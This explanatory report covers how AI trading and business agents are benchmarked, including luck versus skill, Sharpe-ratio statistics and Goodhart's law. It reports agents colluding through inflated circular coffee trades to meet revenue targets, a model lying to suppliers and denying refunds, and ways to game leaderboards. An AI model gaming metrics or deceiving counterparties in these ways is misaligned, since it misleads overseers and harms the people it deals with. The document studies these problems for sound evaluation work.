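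| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluation made these trades rare, but the two Astra agents found another scheme. Near the end, they stopped selling their more expensive coffee to retailers, which affected the market price used for revaluation, and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed.

The counts are too small to estimate how often any model would take part. Even Sonnet's record of no trades in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. Sonnet never ran the first roaster, so the experiments show that it turned down Astra's proposals but not how it would behave with a different partner. Sugiura and colleagues counted a trade only if its price was more than 1.5 times the most a consumer would pay, so they may have missed subtler schemes.

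A single-player test would have missed these circular trades, because they need a willing partner. A model's record of misconduct, like its income, therefore depends partly on its opponents. Astra's record would show no misconduct if the testers had paired it only with Sonnet and counted only completed trades.

### Twenty retailers in one market

In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) put 20 models into the same market as retailers and repeated the experiment ten times. The agents bid against each other for limited stock, then set prices and write a slogan that affects which customers notice them. Each agent starts with 22,500 units of money and plays six steps.

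Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than half of the total profit, averaging 36,589 and 26,104, while the median model made about 1,650. Zheng and colleagues call this a winner-take-most result. It likely happens because money from early sales pays for later bids. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, never submitted a valid bid and made nothing, which left more stock for the other models.

Zheng and colleagues switched off all outside shocks to keep the economy stationary. The agents still changed their slogans after the first step, when they could see what had sold, and the slogans soon became very similar. Because all 20 models always played together, the results cannot show which would still do well without the two Gemini models.

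### Making the scores comparable

Testers can have each agent play many different groups of opponents, so that no result depends on one lucky draw. A trading benchmark listed by Ecosyste.ms rates models from about 2,000 games, and recalculates the ratings 200 times with the games in random order so that the order doesn't affect the ratings. But a single rating still averages over the opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy with the higher average score changes when tit for tat reaches five-eighths of the field, and the average alone doesn't show how close the field was to that point.

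Publishing the result of every pairing solves this, because readers can give more weight to the opponents they expect to meet, but it is expensive. Eight models can fill CoffeeBench's two roaster seats in 36 combinations, including each model against itself. Running each combination three times, at an average of 124 dollars a run, would cost about 13,400 dollars, even with the other four firms unchanged.

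A cheaper method is to test every agent against the same reference opponents, as CoffeeBench does. A model released next year can then face the opponents that this year's models faced. The owner of a commercial model may withdraw it, so a fixed program or a model with openly available weights is a safer reference. Reference opponents also become weak relative to newer models. The leading models earned far more against Qwen3.8-Flash than against Sonnet, and an agent that exploits weak opponents may do badly against strong ones. Testers could use both a fixed set of opponents, for comparisons over time, and a rotating set that includes the newest models.

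None of these methods distinguishes money earned honestly from money earned through a cartel. Testers need to record price agreements, broken promises, false quotes and unpaid refunds separately. They should publish these figures beside profit rather than combine them into one score, which would require putting a dollar value on a lie. In Andon Labs' tests of Opus 4.8, a ranking by money alone would have shown only that the new model did worse.

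### Whether the prompts cause the misconduct

Vending-Bench tells its agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. An agent that forms a cartel under that instruction may be playing a game by its rules, much as an honest person bluffs at poker. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, though the page also repeats the mistake about Opus 5's Arena score.

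CoffeeBench provides better evidence that the prompt matters. There was no misconduct in the main runs, but when the prompt set a revenue target, two Astra agents made inflated trades with each other in all three runs. They made none when the prompt also included either a warning that an auditor would review every transaction or a statement that revenue without economic substance was fraud and not permitted. Average revenue fell from $34,514 to about $17,300, which missed the target, and the agents sold real goods at a loss trying to reach it.

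The prompt cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because models given the same prompt behaved differently. Sonnet refused the trades that Kimi and Gemini usually accepted. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds in the Arena, and that GPT-5.5 beat it without using these tactics. The article relies on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who cites Andon Labs' results but has an obvious interest in them. If his account is right, an agent could win under these instructions without such tactics.

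The prompts are fairly realistic. Companies threaten to replace managers who miss their targets, and such pressure is a well-known cause of accounting fraud. An owner who wants an agent to make money might easily write a similar prompt without thinking about cartels.

The frequencies in these tests are therefore best read as describing what a model does under a particular instruction, with particular partners. They can be used to compare models in the same conditions, but not to predict how often a deployed agent would cheat. Running each model with several prompts, from a neutral one to an explicit ban, would show how much pressure it takes before it misbehaves and whether a ban reliably stops it.

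## Separating skill from luck

Luck could explain many of the results described so far. Testers can estimate how much luck to expect before any agent trades, using only the length of the test.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose that an agent's daily returns above the risk-free rate are independent of each other and have a standard deviation of σ. Over T days, their average has a standard error of σ/√T. The daily Sharpe ratio is this average divided by σ, so its standard error is about 1/√T. A year has about 252 trading days, and analysts turn a daily ratio into an annual one by multiplying it by √252. The standard error grows by the same factor:

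standard error ≈ √252 / √T = 1/√Y

where Y is the length of the test in years. This treats σ as known. Having to estimate it from the same returns increases the error by less than 1% for an annual ratio of 2.

Over fifty trading days, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.2. A true ratio of 1 reaches two standard errors after about four years, and a ratio of 0.5 after about sixteen. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) gives 43 years for a ratio of 0.5 at 99.9% confidence, which is consistent with these figures. Even after four or sixteen years, the measured ratio will fall below two standard errors about half the time through bad luck. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a true ratio of 1 needs about eight years.

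Checking the account every hour doesn't shorten the test, because the formula depends on the number of years, not the number of measurements. More trades may not help either, since trades made on the same day are affected by the same market movements. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found that error margins calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, and its researchers now count market days instead. Frequent trading shortens the test only if the bets are largely unrelated, because unrelated bets raise the true ratio. An agent with a true ratio of 5 would need only about 40 trading days.

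LiveTradeBench reports annualized Sharpe ratios from 0.60 to 2.64 for 21 agents trading stocks. The highest is only 1.2 standard errors above zero, so the test can't show that any of the agents would have a positive ratio in the long run.

### Comparing agents on the same days

It is easier to show that one agent is better than another if both traded on the same days. When a rally lifts both accounts, subtracting one result from the other cancels that shared luck. For two equally volatile accounts whose daily returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between their ratios is about

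√(2(1 − ρ)/Y)

Over 50 days, the error is 3.2 for uncorrelated accounts and 1.0 for accounts with a correlation of 0.9. The higher correlation reduces the error as much as running the test ten times as long would.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, used this kind of comparison on a trading system he had designed. Over nine years, the system had a ratio of −0.12 (95% interval −0.77 to 0.49). Holding gold, the asset it traded, had a ratio of 1.04 (0.42 to 1.62). The intervals overlap slightly, but a test of the daily differences in return gave a p-value below 0.001.

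Comparing two agents over the same days cancels only the luck they have in common. If one agent holds more stock, it will still gain more from a rising market.

### Three controls for three errors

Factor regression deals with differences in what the agents hold. It fits the equation

rₜ = α + β₁f₁ₜ + β₂f₂ₜ + … + εₜ

to the daily results. Here rₜ is the agent's return above the risk-free rate, each f is the return on the market or on a common type of share, each β is the agent's exposure to it, and εₜ is the unexplained remainder. The software chooses α and the β values that make the squared remainders as small as possible in total. The result, α, is the average return that the exposures do not explain.

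This avoids crediting an agent for returns that anyone holding similar shares would have earned, but α still includes luck. If the remaining returns have a volatility of 10% a year, the standard error of annualized α is 10 percentage points after one year and 22 points after 50 trading days.

The equation also assumes constant exposures, although agents often change their holdings. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a test of models that predict share prices from news. It estimates each stock's exposure to the market and its sector from the previous 252 trading days, then subtracts the part of the stock's return that those exposures explain. Because the adjustment is made to each stock's return rather than the agent's portfolio, it works however often an agent trades.

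A random-choice baseline addresses a different error, crediting an agent for choosing well when most of the available choices made money. One of Gencay's portfolios held random amounts of 39 exchange-traded funds and gained 23% over nine years. A tester can run thousands of such portfolios and see how many beat the agent. The random portfolios should trade as often as the agent, hold as many positions and pay the same costs, or the comparison will partly measure those differences. Matching the sector and day of each choice, as Wang did, also keeps an agent from looking skilled because it happened to choose a sector that did well.

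Repeating a run with new seeds averages out the model's random choice of words. If results follow a normal distribution, the average gap of 5.2 points between runs in rta-bench-1 implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run and a standard error of about 1.5 points for the average of nine runs.

Repeating a test over the same period does not remove the luck of that period. Gencay had GPT-4.1 search for a trading strategy five separate times, and all five searches arrived at the same family of strategies, which shows that the search is repeatable. But the strategies all traded through the same four years. The winners gained 26% to 33% between 2022 and 2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Investing equally in all the stocks over that period gained 41%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60.

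None of these controls corrects for unrealistic rules for filling orders. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) changed only these rules, keeping the agents, prices and performance measure the same. This often changed the agents' ranking in a simulated market with two assets, but rankings agreed more when agents could choose from a wider range of assets. Testers can check for this error by scoring the same decisions under several plausible sets of rules.

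### The best of many

The winner on a leaderboard is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose 20 independent entrants have no skill, and therefore a true ratio of zero. Their measured ratios over 50 days will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured ratio will average about 4.2. With 100 entrants, that average rises to about 5.6.

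GPT-4.1 had the best ratio in LiveTradeBench's share test, 2.64. This is well below 4.2, but the 21 entrants were not independent. They traded the same shares on the same days, so much of their luck was shared. If they were all equally skilled and their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the best of them would be expected to finish about 1.3 above the average ratio. With a correlation of 0.95, the expected gap would be about 0.9. GPT-4.1 finished 1.2 above the average, which is roughly what luck would produce in either case.

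Selection also happens before a leaderboard exists. A developer may try 50 prompts and enter only the best, or a researcher may try several definitions of success. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that one of 35 overlapping definitions gave a result clearly above zero, and treats this as what chance would produce.

Dehkordi and colleagues guarded against this by keeping prices for January to July 2026 sealed until they had made every choice. They had trained a model on company news, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's share movements in the last quarter of 2025, but only 0.020 in the sealed test. They also picked out conditions in which the model did especially well in the second half of 2025, with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8, but these failed in 2026 too. A sealed test protects against any amount of earlier searching, but only the first time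 it is used.

### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

When no sealed data remain, a tester can raise the standard to match the amount of searching. Bailey and López de Prado proposed a way to do this in 2014. It starts by calculating the ratio that the best of N attempts would be expected to reach without skill:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts, so its square root is their standard deviation. The expression in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(x) is the value that a fraction x of that distribution lies below, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. For 20 attempts, the expression gives 1.90, close to the exact figure of 1.87.

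The Deflated Sharpe Ratio then compares the observed ratio SR with this threshold:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) SR²) ]

Both ratios are per observation, usually per day, and T is the number of observations. Φ converts the result into a probability, and the usual standard for passing is 0.95. The denominator adjusts for the skewness of the returns, γ₃, which is negative for a strategy with many small gains and a few large losses, and for their kurtosis, γ₄, which is high when extreme days are common. For a strategy with a positive ratio, negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the denominator larger, which lowers the probability if the ratio is above the threshold.

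With a single attempt planned in advance, there is no selection to correct for, so the threshold is zero. The threshold for a search of 10,000 candidates is about 1.5 times as high as for a search of 100, if the ratios are equally spread out in both searches.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but they rarely are. For example, a trading rule that averages the last 50 days of prices is almost the same attempt as one that averages the last 51. *VST* (2026), which selected portfolios from 852 correlated candidates, therefore treats the threshold for 852 attempts as an upper limit. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates the number of effectively independent attempts. Both approaches require a complete record of the attempts, which people who report only the best result usually leave out.

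### Counting every attempt

Gencay built a system that automatically records every strategy it tests. The language model cannot write its own code and must assemble each strategy from a menu of approved measurements and rules. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large US stocks, 99 of them valid. The system tested them on data from 2017 to 2021 and then tried the best one on data from 2022 to 2025, with trading costs included. The record contained 102 attempts, counting the strategies used for comparison.

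| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Equal investment in all stocks | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| SPY, the S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Planted leak | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |

GPT-4.1's winning strategy bought stocks that had fallen and bet against stocks that had risen, taking trading volume into account. Its ratio of 1.69 was 0.48 above the threshold of 1.21. Multiplying 0.48 by √5, for five years of data, gives 1.07, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. The strategy needed a ratio of about 1.95 to pass, although 1.69 would have passed easily if it had been the only strategy tested. In the later period it gained 4.7% in total, while the equal investment gained 40.8%.

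The system rejected every strategy found by a language model. Claude Sonnet 5's best strategy on the same task had a ratio of 0.44 but later lost 29%. The five repeated GPT-4.1 searches also failed, although their strategies made money in the later years. In a separate test with 39 exchange-traded funds, GPT-4.1's best strategy had a ratio of 0.37 in the first ten years and −0.23 in the next nine.

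Gencay also calculated the probability of backtest overfitting. The method divides the first period into 16 blocks and repeatedly splits them into two halves. Each time, it finds the best strategy in one half and checks whether that strategy ranks below the median in the other. In the exchange-traded fund test this happened 80% of the time, which correctly indicated that the winner would probably disappoint. In the 100-strategy search the figure was only 1%, yet that winner also collapsed. Most of the other candidates lost money, so a strategy could keep a high rank among them without being good.

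The passive investments passed, which shows that the system does not reject everything. Their figures in the table are not corrected for searching, because nobody had searched for them. A correction for 102 attempts would have reduced them to 0.45 and 0.31. Gencay's final standard requires the 95% interval for the ratio in the later period to lie above zero. Over nine years, both SPY and an equal investment in the 39 funds met it. SPY's ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.53.

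Over the four years from 2022 to 2025, SPY's ratio of 0.67 was about 1.3 standard errors above zero, so it would probably have failed by the same standard. A strategy can therefore fail because the test is short, and the rejections do not prove that language models cannot find good strategies. Passing does not prove skill either, since SPY passed because shares rose over a long period, and its return is almost entirely factor exposure. Showing skill requires both the correction for searching and a factor regression.

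The record also covers only searches made inside the system. It omits strategies that other people tried, though a model may have read about thousands of them. Gencay's own trading system was counted as a single attempt, even though the first test period included the years of its development. This generous count did not affect the verdict, because the system failed anyway.

The planted leak gave a strategy the next day's returns. The strategy's Sharpe ratio of about 35 passed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, the overfitting check and the test on later data. These methods detect results that could be due to chance, but the profits came from the leak, which continued into the later period. Gencay suggests suspecting the data when the ratio has two digits. A smaller leak could produce a believable ratio of 2, so testers need to check for leaks directly, as Wang did by randomising future data.

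### Scoring the process

If a month of returns contains too much luck to rank agents, testers can score how the agents work instead. LiveMACEBench, described in *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), scores both returns and how the agents work. From April 13 to May 13, 2026, five models paper-traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares. They made decisions every four hours and kept the same account throughout, starting with $10,000. Cryptocurrency trades every day of the year, so the test lasted about a twelfth of a trading year, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 3.5.

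Each model ran in a basic version and in four others. One could search for extra tools, one had a memory that lasted between decisions, one had to follow a set of trading rules, and one divided the work among several cooperating agents. Zhao and colleagues gave these four versions a process score for how well the agent used its added feature. Every day, they ranked the models by return so far and by process score so far, and counted how often two models swapped places.

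| Version | Swaps in the return ranking | Swaps in the process ranking | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search | 21 | 0 | 180 |
| Memory | 19 | 5 | 280 |
| Trading rules | 19 | 8 | 300 |
| Cooperating agents | 29 | 2 | 180 |

Process scores are more stable partly because a model's habits show up in every decision, while its return also depends on what prices do next. Each model's cooperation score, for example, is an average over 161 to 170 decisions. One month was enough to distinguish DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.806 (95% interval 0.783 to 0.830), from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.738 (0.721 to 0.755).

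The swap counts can miss real changes because both rankings cover all results since the first day. Suppose one model averages 0.9 for 15 days while its rival averages 0.8, and their averages are then reversed for 14 days. The first model keeps the higher overall average throughout, so the count shows no swap. Ranking each week separately would be a stricter test of stability.

### Matched accounts

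Zhao and colleagues also compared agents built on the same model over the same days. The basic agent had ten fixed tools, while the tool-search agent could choose from 305. The memory agent had the basic tools and could also save lessons and look them up later, though it started with none saved. The table shows each account's return over the month.

| Model | Basic | With tool search | With memory |
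|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −2.07% | 7.79% | 0.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 7.09% | 1.78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.73% | 1.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.46% | No valid run | 2.14% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 2.55% | 0.33% |

Tool search raised returns by an average of 3.8 points, with a standard error of 3.1 across the four models. Memory lowered them by 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, even though matching removed both shared market luck and differences between models.

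Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect of memory on returns depends on the model, but luck could be a simpler explanation. The models with the worst basic returns gained the most from both features, and Qwen3-Max, which had the best basic return, lost the most. If luck had largely determined the basic returns, we would expect this pattern, because a second run would be unlikely to repeat unusually good or bad luck. Each version ran only once, so the results cannot separate luck from a real difference between models. Several basic runs of each model would make it possible to tell them apart.

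The evidence that memory reduced large losses is more consistent. All five memory accounts had smaller average losses in their worst 5% of hours, and four had smaller maximum drawdowns. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to lessons about controlling risk. In one case, DeepSeek's memory agent retrieved a rule to wait for higher trading volume and left $9,330 in cash, while the basic agent held cryptocurrencies that performed poorly. But Qwen3-Max's memory agent followed its saved rules and missed a rise in the cryptocurrency Solana that the basic agent profited from.

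Holding more cash would reduce large losses for any agent, whether or not the lessons in its memory were good. A factor regression, or a comparison with a basic agent told to hold the same amount of cash, would show whether memory had any further effect.

### Stable scores and valid scores

A score is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A judge that always preferred long explanations would give consistent scores but could still judge trading decisions poorly.

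Language models produced only some of the process scores. Programs calculated the scores for following rules and cooperating entirely. For tool use, ratings by Qwen3.5-397B made up 55% of the score, and a program calculated the rest from facts such as how many calls were valid. Three of the contestants, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, gave all the scores for using memory. All three ranked Grok first, ahead of themselves, and Gemini last. But their scores for Gemini ranged from 0.340 to 0.665, so the score depends heavily on the judge.

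Zhao and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judge the same 680 records of tool use, and it ranked the four models in the same order as the first judge. The two judges' ratings of whether the agent had gathered enough information were within 0.1 of each other in 95.6% of cases, but their ratings of whether it had used its tools efficiently were that close in only 69.4%. The matching order supports the ranking's reliability but is weaker evidence of its validity, because two language models may share the same mistaken preferences.

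Scores calculated by a program can be invalid too. On May 11, Qwen3-Max's team of agents received a perfect cooperation score because every scored role took part and the final decision cited all their evidence, but the manager had ignored two agents' advice to take smaller positions or borrow less. GPT-5.4 scored 0.25 on April 16 after consulting a single specialist, although that specialist had answered the question and there was no conflict to resolve. The score measures participation and citation, which are only proxies for good cooperation.

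In another case, the judge caught an error that the program's score missed. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that two of its holdings had exceeded a 15% limit and sold some of each to fix this, but neither had exceeded it. The program gave full marks because the trades obeyed the rules, while the judge gave the agent's reasoning 0.2 out of 1. The judge was given the program's findings, so this case does not show that it would have caught the error without them.

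A month of returns is not enough to establish whether the process scores are valid. Grok had the lowest score for tool use and the highest return with tool search, but luck affects returns so much that four accounts provide almost no evidence either way. Testers could get better evidence by planting known faults in the records, such as a conclusion that contradicts the data the agent retrieved, and checking whether the judge lowers the score. They could also use a simulated business in which they know the best action each day, and check whether agents with higher process scores choose it more often.

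## How changing tests reduce gaming

Changing a test can stop an agent from reusing memorised answers, but a lucky agent can still get the highest score. Both problems fall under Goodhart's law, because someone who picks the agent with the highest score gets less ability than the score implied. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four such mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Changing the test affects each one differently.

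### Four ways a score can fail

In the regressional variant, the score M equals the true goal G plus random noise. An agent with a very high score probably has above-average skill, but also above-average luck. Choosing the winner of a 50-day trading contest selects for both, and changing the test doesn't remove this problem. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a statistical correction can allow for the luck. These views are compatible, because a correction gives a better estimate of the winner's skill but can't show whether another agent was more skilled but less lucky.

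The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for extreme ones. Among trading agents that borrow nothing, a higher return may well indicate better judgment. But the highest returns in a rising month may come from agents that borrowed twenty times their own money, whose higher returns mostly indicate recklessness. Unlike a live test confined to one rising month, a test that spans several market regimes helps, because the reckless agents lose heavily when the market turns. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can work out in advance where strong optimisation will break a measure. If so, testers can't set a safe maximum score and have to keep checking high scorers under new conditions.

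In the causal variant, someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic judge may learn to reward length, and a model trained on that judge's scores then writes longer answers that are no better. In agent tests, training on leaked solutions works this way. New problems prevent it because the old solutions no longer fit, but they don't prevent a developer from exploiting the scoring rule. LiveMACEBench's cooperation score, for example, rewards a team of trading agents for citing every specialist, and a developer could train a team to do that on any day and in any market.

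Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that the causal variant disappears when people only choose between finished algorithms, since choosing one does not change how well it works. A buyer comparing finished agents can still end up with one that learned shortcuts, if its developers had already trained it for the test.

The adversarial variant involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. In agent testing, a developer who wants sales can game the measure in a similar way, and so can the agent itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak to actively manipulate their measure. By 2026, two copies of GPT-6 Astra in CoffeeBench were inflating their revenue by selling each other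 coffee.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret from adversaries, though it says this would probably not work against a superintelligent one. A changing test provides a limited form of this secrecy, because nobody knows the next set of problems or prices even if everyone knows the rules.

The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. A developer who enters 50 versions of an agent under different names is gaming the ranking (the adversarial variant), but the highest-scoring version rises through luck (the regressional variant).

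### Learning the answers from the scores

Each published score on a fixed test reveals a little about the answers, even when the organiser keeps them secret. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

Suppose that a test has n hidden items and a developer makes k submissions. If the developer prepares them all before seeing any score, the largest error in the scores is at most of the order of

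√(log k / n)

For 1,000 items and 100 submissions, this is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows as

√(k / n)

which is about 0.3 for the same numbers. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better guides to how fast the error grows than to its exact size. With 1,000 submissions, the first figure rises only to 0.08, while the second rises to 1, at which point the score guarantees nothing.

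Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sheets of random answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final entry answers each question the way most of the kept sheets do. With 1,000 questions and 100 random sheets, the attacker keeps about half the sheets, which score about 51.3% on average. Their majority vote would score about 57%. With 1,000 sheets, it would score about 71%. Submitting the best single sheet would score about 54% in the first case and 55% in the second. On new questions, all these entries would be right half the time.

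Honest analysts can make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held back for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict more than 50% of the labels. The analyst combined 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and measured over 63% accuracy on the held-back data. The score was too high because the analyst had used the held-back data both to choose the attributes and to test them.

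Dwork and colleagues propose a method for reusing the held-back data. The analyst submits a claim, such as the accuracy of a program on the training data, and software compares it with the accuracy on the held-back data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the software returns the held-back figure with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%. In a second simulation, with 20 weakly informative attributes, the analyst could still build a good predictor. The method allows an enormous number of checks, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues note that the only safe approach known before was to collect new held-back data whenever an analysis depended on earlier checks, which is what a test that changes every round does.

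Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so small lucky gains tell the entrant nothing. Its error grows at most as

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

which is 0.23 for 100 submissions on 1,000 items and 0.24 for 1,000 submissions, again without constants. The advantage over an ordinary leaderboard is therefore modest at first but becomes large with many submissions. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary scores quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's remained close to the truth.

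An entrant can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so someone with ten accounts could force the organiser to collect ten times as much data. Blum and Hardt suggest attaching a Ladder to each place in the ranking instead of to each entrant, so that the protection doesn't depend on entrants using a single account.

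Overfitting of this kind isn't inevitable. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a competition in which programs judged the quality of photos. They found no sign of inflated public scores, as the leading entries did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on a larger set of private data. Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are, in effect, applying the Ladder themselves. This is more reassuring about people who submit a few times a week than about a coding agent that can submit a new version every few minutes and adjust it to each score.

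Neither method helps if a model's training data already contains the answers. Their guarantees also assume that test items are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, and market days are not.

### Outcomes that do not exist yet

A model cannot have memorised the answers to a live test whose outcomes are still in the future. How much this matters depends on how much memorisation was raising scores, which testers can estimate by comparing a model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff.

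Two projects from 2024 compared how models did on older and newer problems. LiveCodeBench collected programming problems with their publication dates, and found that some of DeepSeek's coding models did markedly worse on problems published from about September 2023. GSM1k was a new set of school arithmetic problems that matched a well-known older set in style and difficulty. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new set, which suggests that they had partly learned the old problems, but the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all.

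Removing memorisation may change scores in market tests much less than a direct test of memory suggests. The models in rta-bench-1 could recall past price moves when Wang asked about them, but showed no sign of trading better as a result.

A lower score on newer items can also mean that the newer items are harder. GSM1k controls for this by matching the difficulty of the old problems. A tester can also compare two models with different training dates. Suppose that model A, trained on data up to the end of 2025, scores 80% on items from 2025 and 60% on items from 2026. Model B, whose training data covers both years, scores 82% and 78%. B's fall of 4 points is a rough estimate of how much harder the newer items are, so 16 of the 20 points that A lost remain unexplained. Some of those 16 points may reflect useful knowledge rather than memorised answers. A programming model that has read about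 this year's software should do better on this year's problems, and a tester may want to give it credit for that.

### New problems from an old source

A simulator can produce new conditions at any time, so leaked details of earlier runs are no longer useful. If an agent has learned that the drinks shop's supplier fails on day 40 under one seed, it gains nothing when the tester switches to another. But it may also have learned patterns that hold under every seed, such as suppliers always failing after three late deliveries, and changing the seed doesn't protect against that. ForecastBench has a similar weakness, since developers know where many of its new questions will come from.

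New items also solve the problem of repeated submission if developers must finish their agents before the organiser draws the items. If 100 finished agents then each answer the same 1,000 new questions once, the error is again on the order of 0.07, no matter how many earlier rounds the developers learned from. If developers can keep adjusting their agents during the round, the larger worst-case figure applies.

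How the organiser chooses new items also matters. One approach is to find cases that the current best model gets wrong, add them to the data, train a new model and repeat. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) that models improve at first under this approach, but that progress can stall after only three rounds, and that errors in the answers make matters worse. A more complicated design, in which later rounds build on several earlier branches, guarantees more progress. The result shows that a benchmark can keep changing and exposing mistakes without leading to better models. It doesn't imply that a ranking becomes wrong after three rounds, and it doesn't apply directly to tests that take their questions from the news or the market, because they don't choose items in this way.

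### Outcomes that many outsiders produce

A developer who can't predict an outcome might try to change it. This is difficult when the outcome depends on thousands of people who have no interest in the test. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI tools that review code. These tools comment on pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to projects on GitHub. The benchmark counts a suggestion as useful if the programmer acts on it.

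Every day, the benchmark's software collects new pull requests that these tools have reviewed, up to 500 per tool. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the programmer fixed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Suppose a tool makes four suggestions, the programmer fixes five problems, and three of the suggestions match a fix. The tool's precision, the share of its suggestions that matched a fix, is 75%. Its recall, the share of the fixed problems that it had pointed out, is 60%. The default score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, or 67%. Making many trivial suggestions lowers a tool's precision, and making very few suggestions lowers its recall.

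By 2026 the benchmark had evaluated more than 500,000 pull requests from 18 tools. In over half of the reviewed pull requests, no person did anything visible after the review, so the software could not distinguish bad suggestions from unread ones. The default filters, which keep 41% of the data, require a human response, exclude pull requests opened by bot accounts, and accept at most 50 pull requests for any combination of author, project and tool.

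This limit protects large tools much better than small ones. A competitor could set up a project, install a rival's tool and ignore all its advice while making unrelated changes to get past the filter. If the tool's precision is 60% over 20,000 scored pull requests, 50 hostile ones would lower it by about 0.15 percentage points. If the tool has only 800 scored pull requests, the same 50 would lower its precision by 3.5 points, and ten such projects would bring it down to 37%. A stricter filter that admits only projects with several contributors would make this attack harder, but the default ranking does not use it.

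Zhang and colleagues list this kind of sabotage among five possible ways to game the benchmark. A company could also deploy its tool only in projects that accept most suggestions, write comments that the judging model finds easy to match, flood programmers with trivial advice, or improve its tool temporarily when it expects to be measured. Zhang and colleagues argue that the filters, continuous measurement and occasional human checks make each of these harder. Unlike Blum and Hardt, however, they did not test this by attacking their own benchmark.

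The programmers may also become less independent of the companies. If one company makes both a coding agent and a review tool, the agent could automatically accept the tool's suggestions. The filter that excludes bot accounts would miss this if a person submitted the agent's work from their own account.

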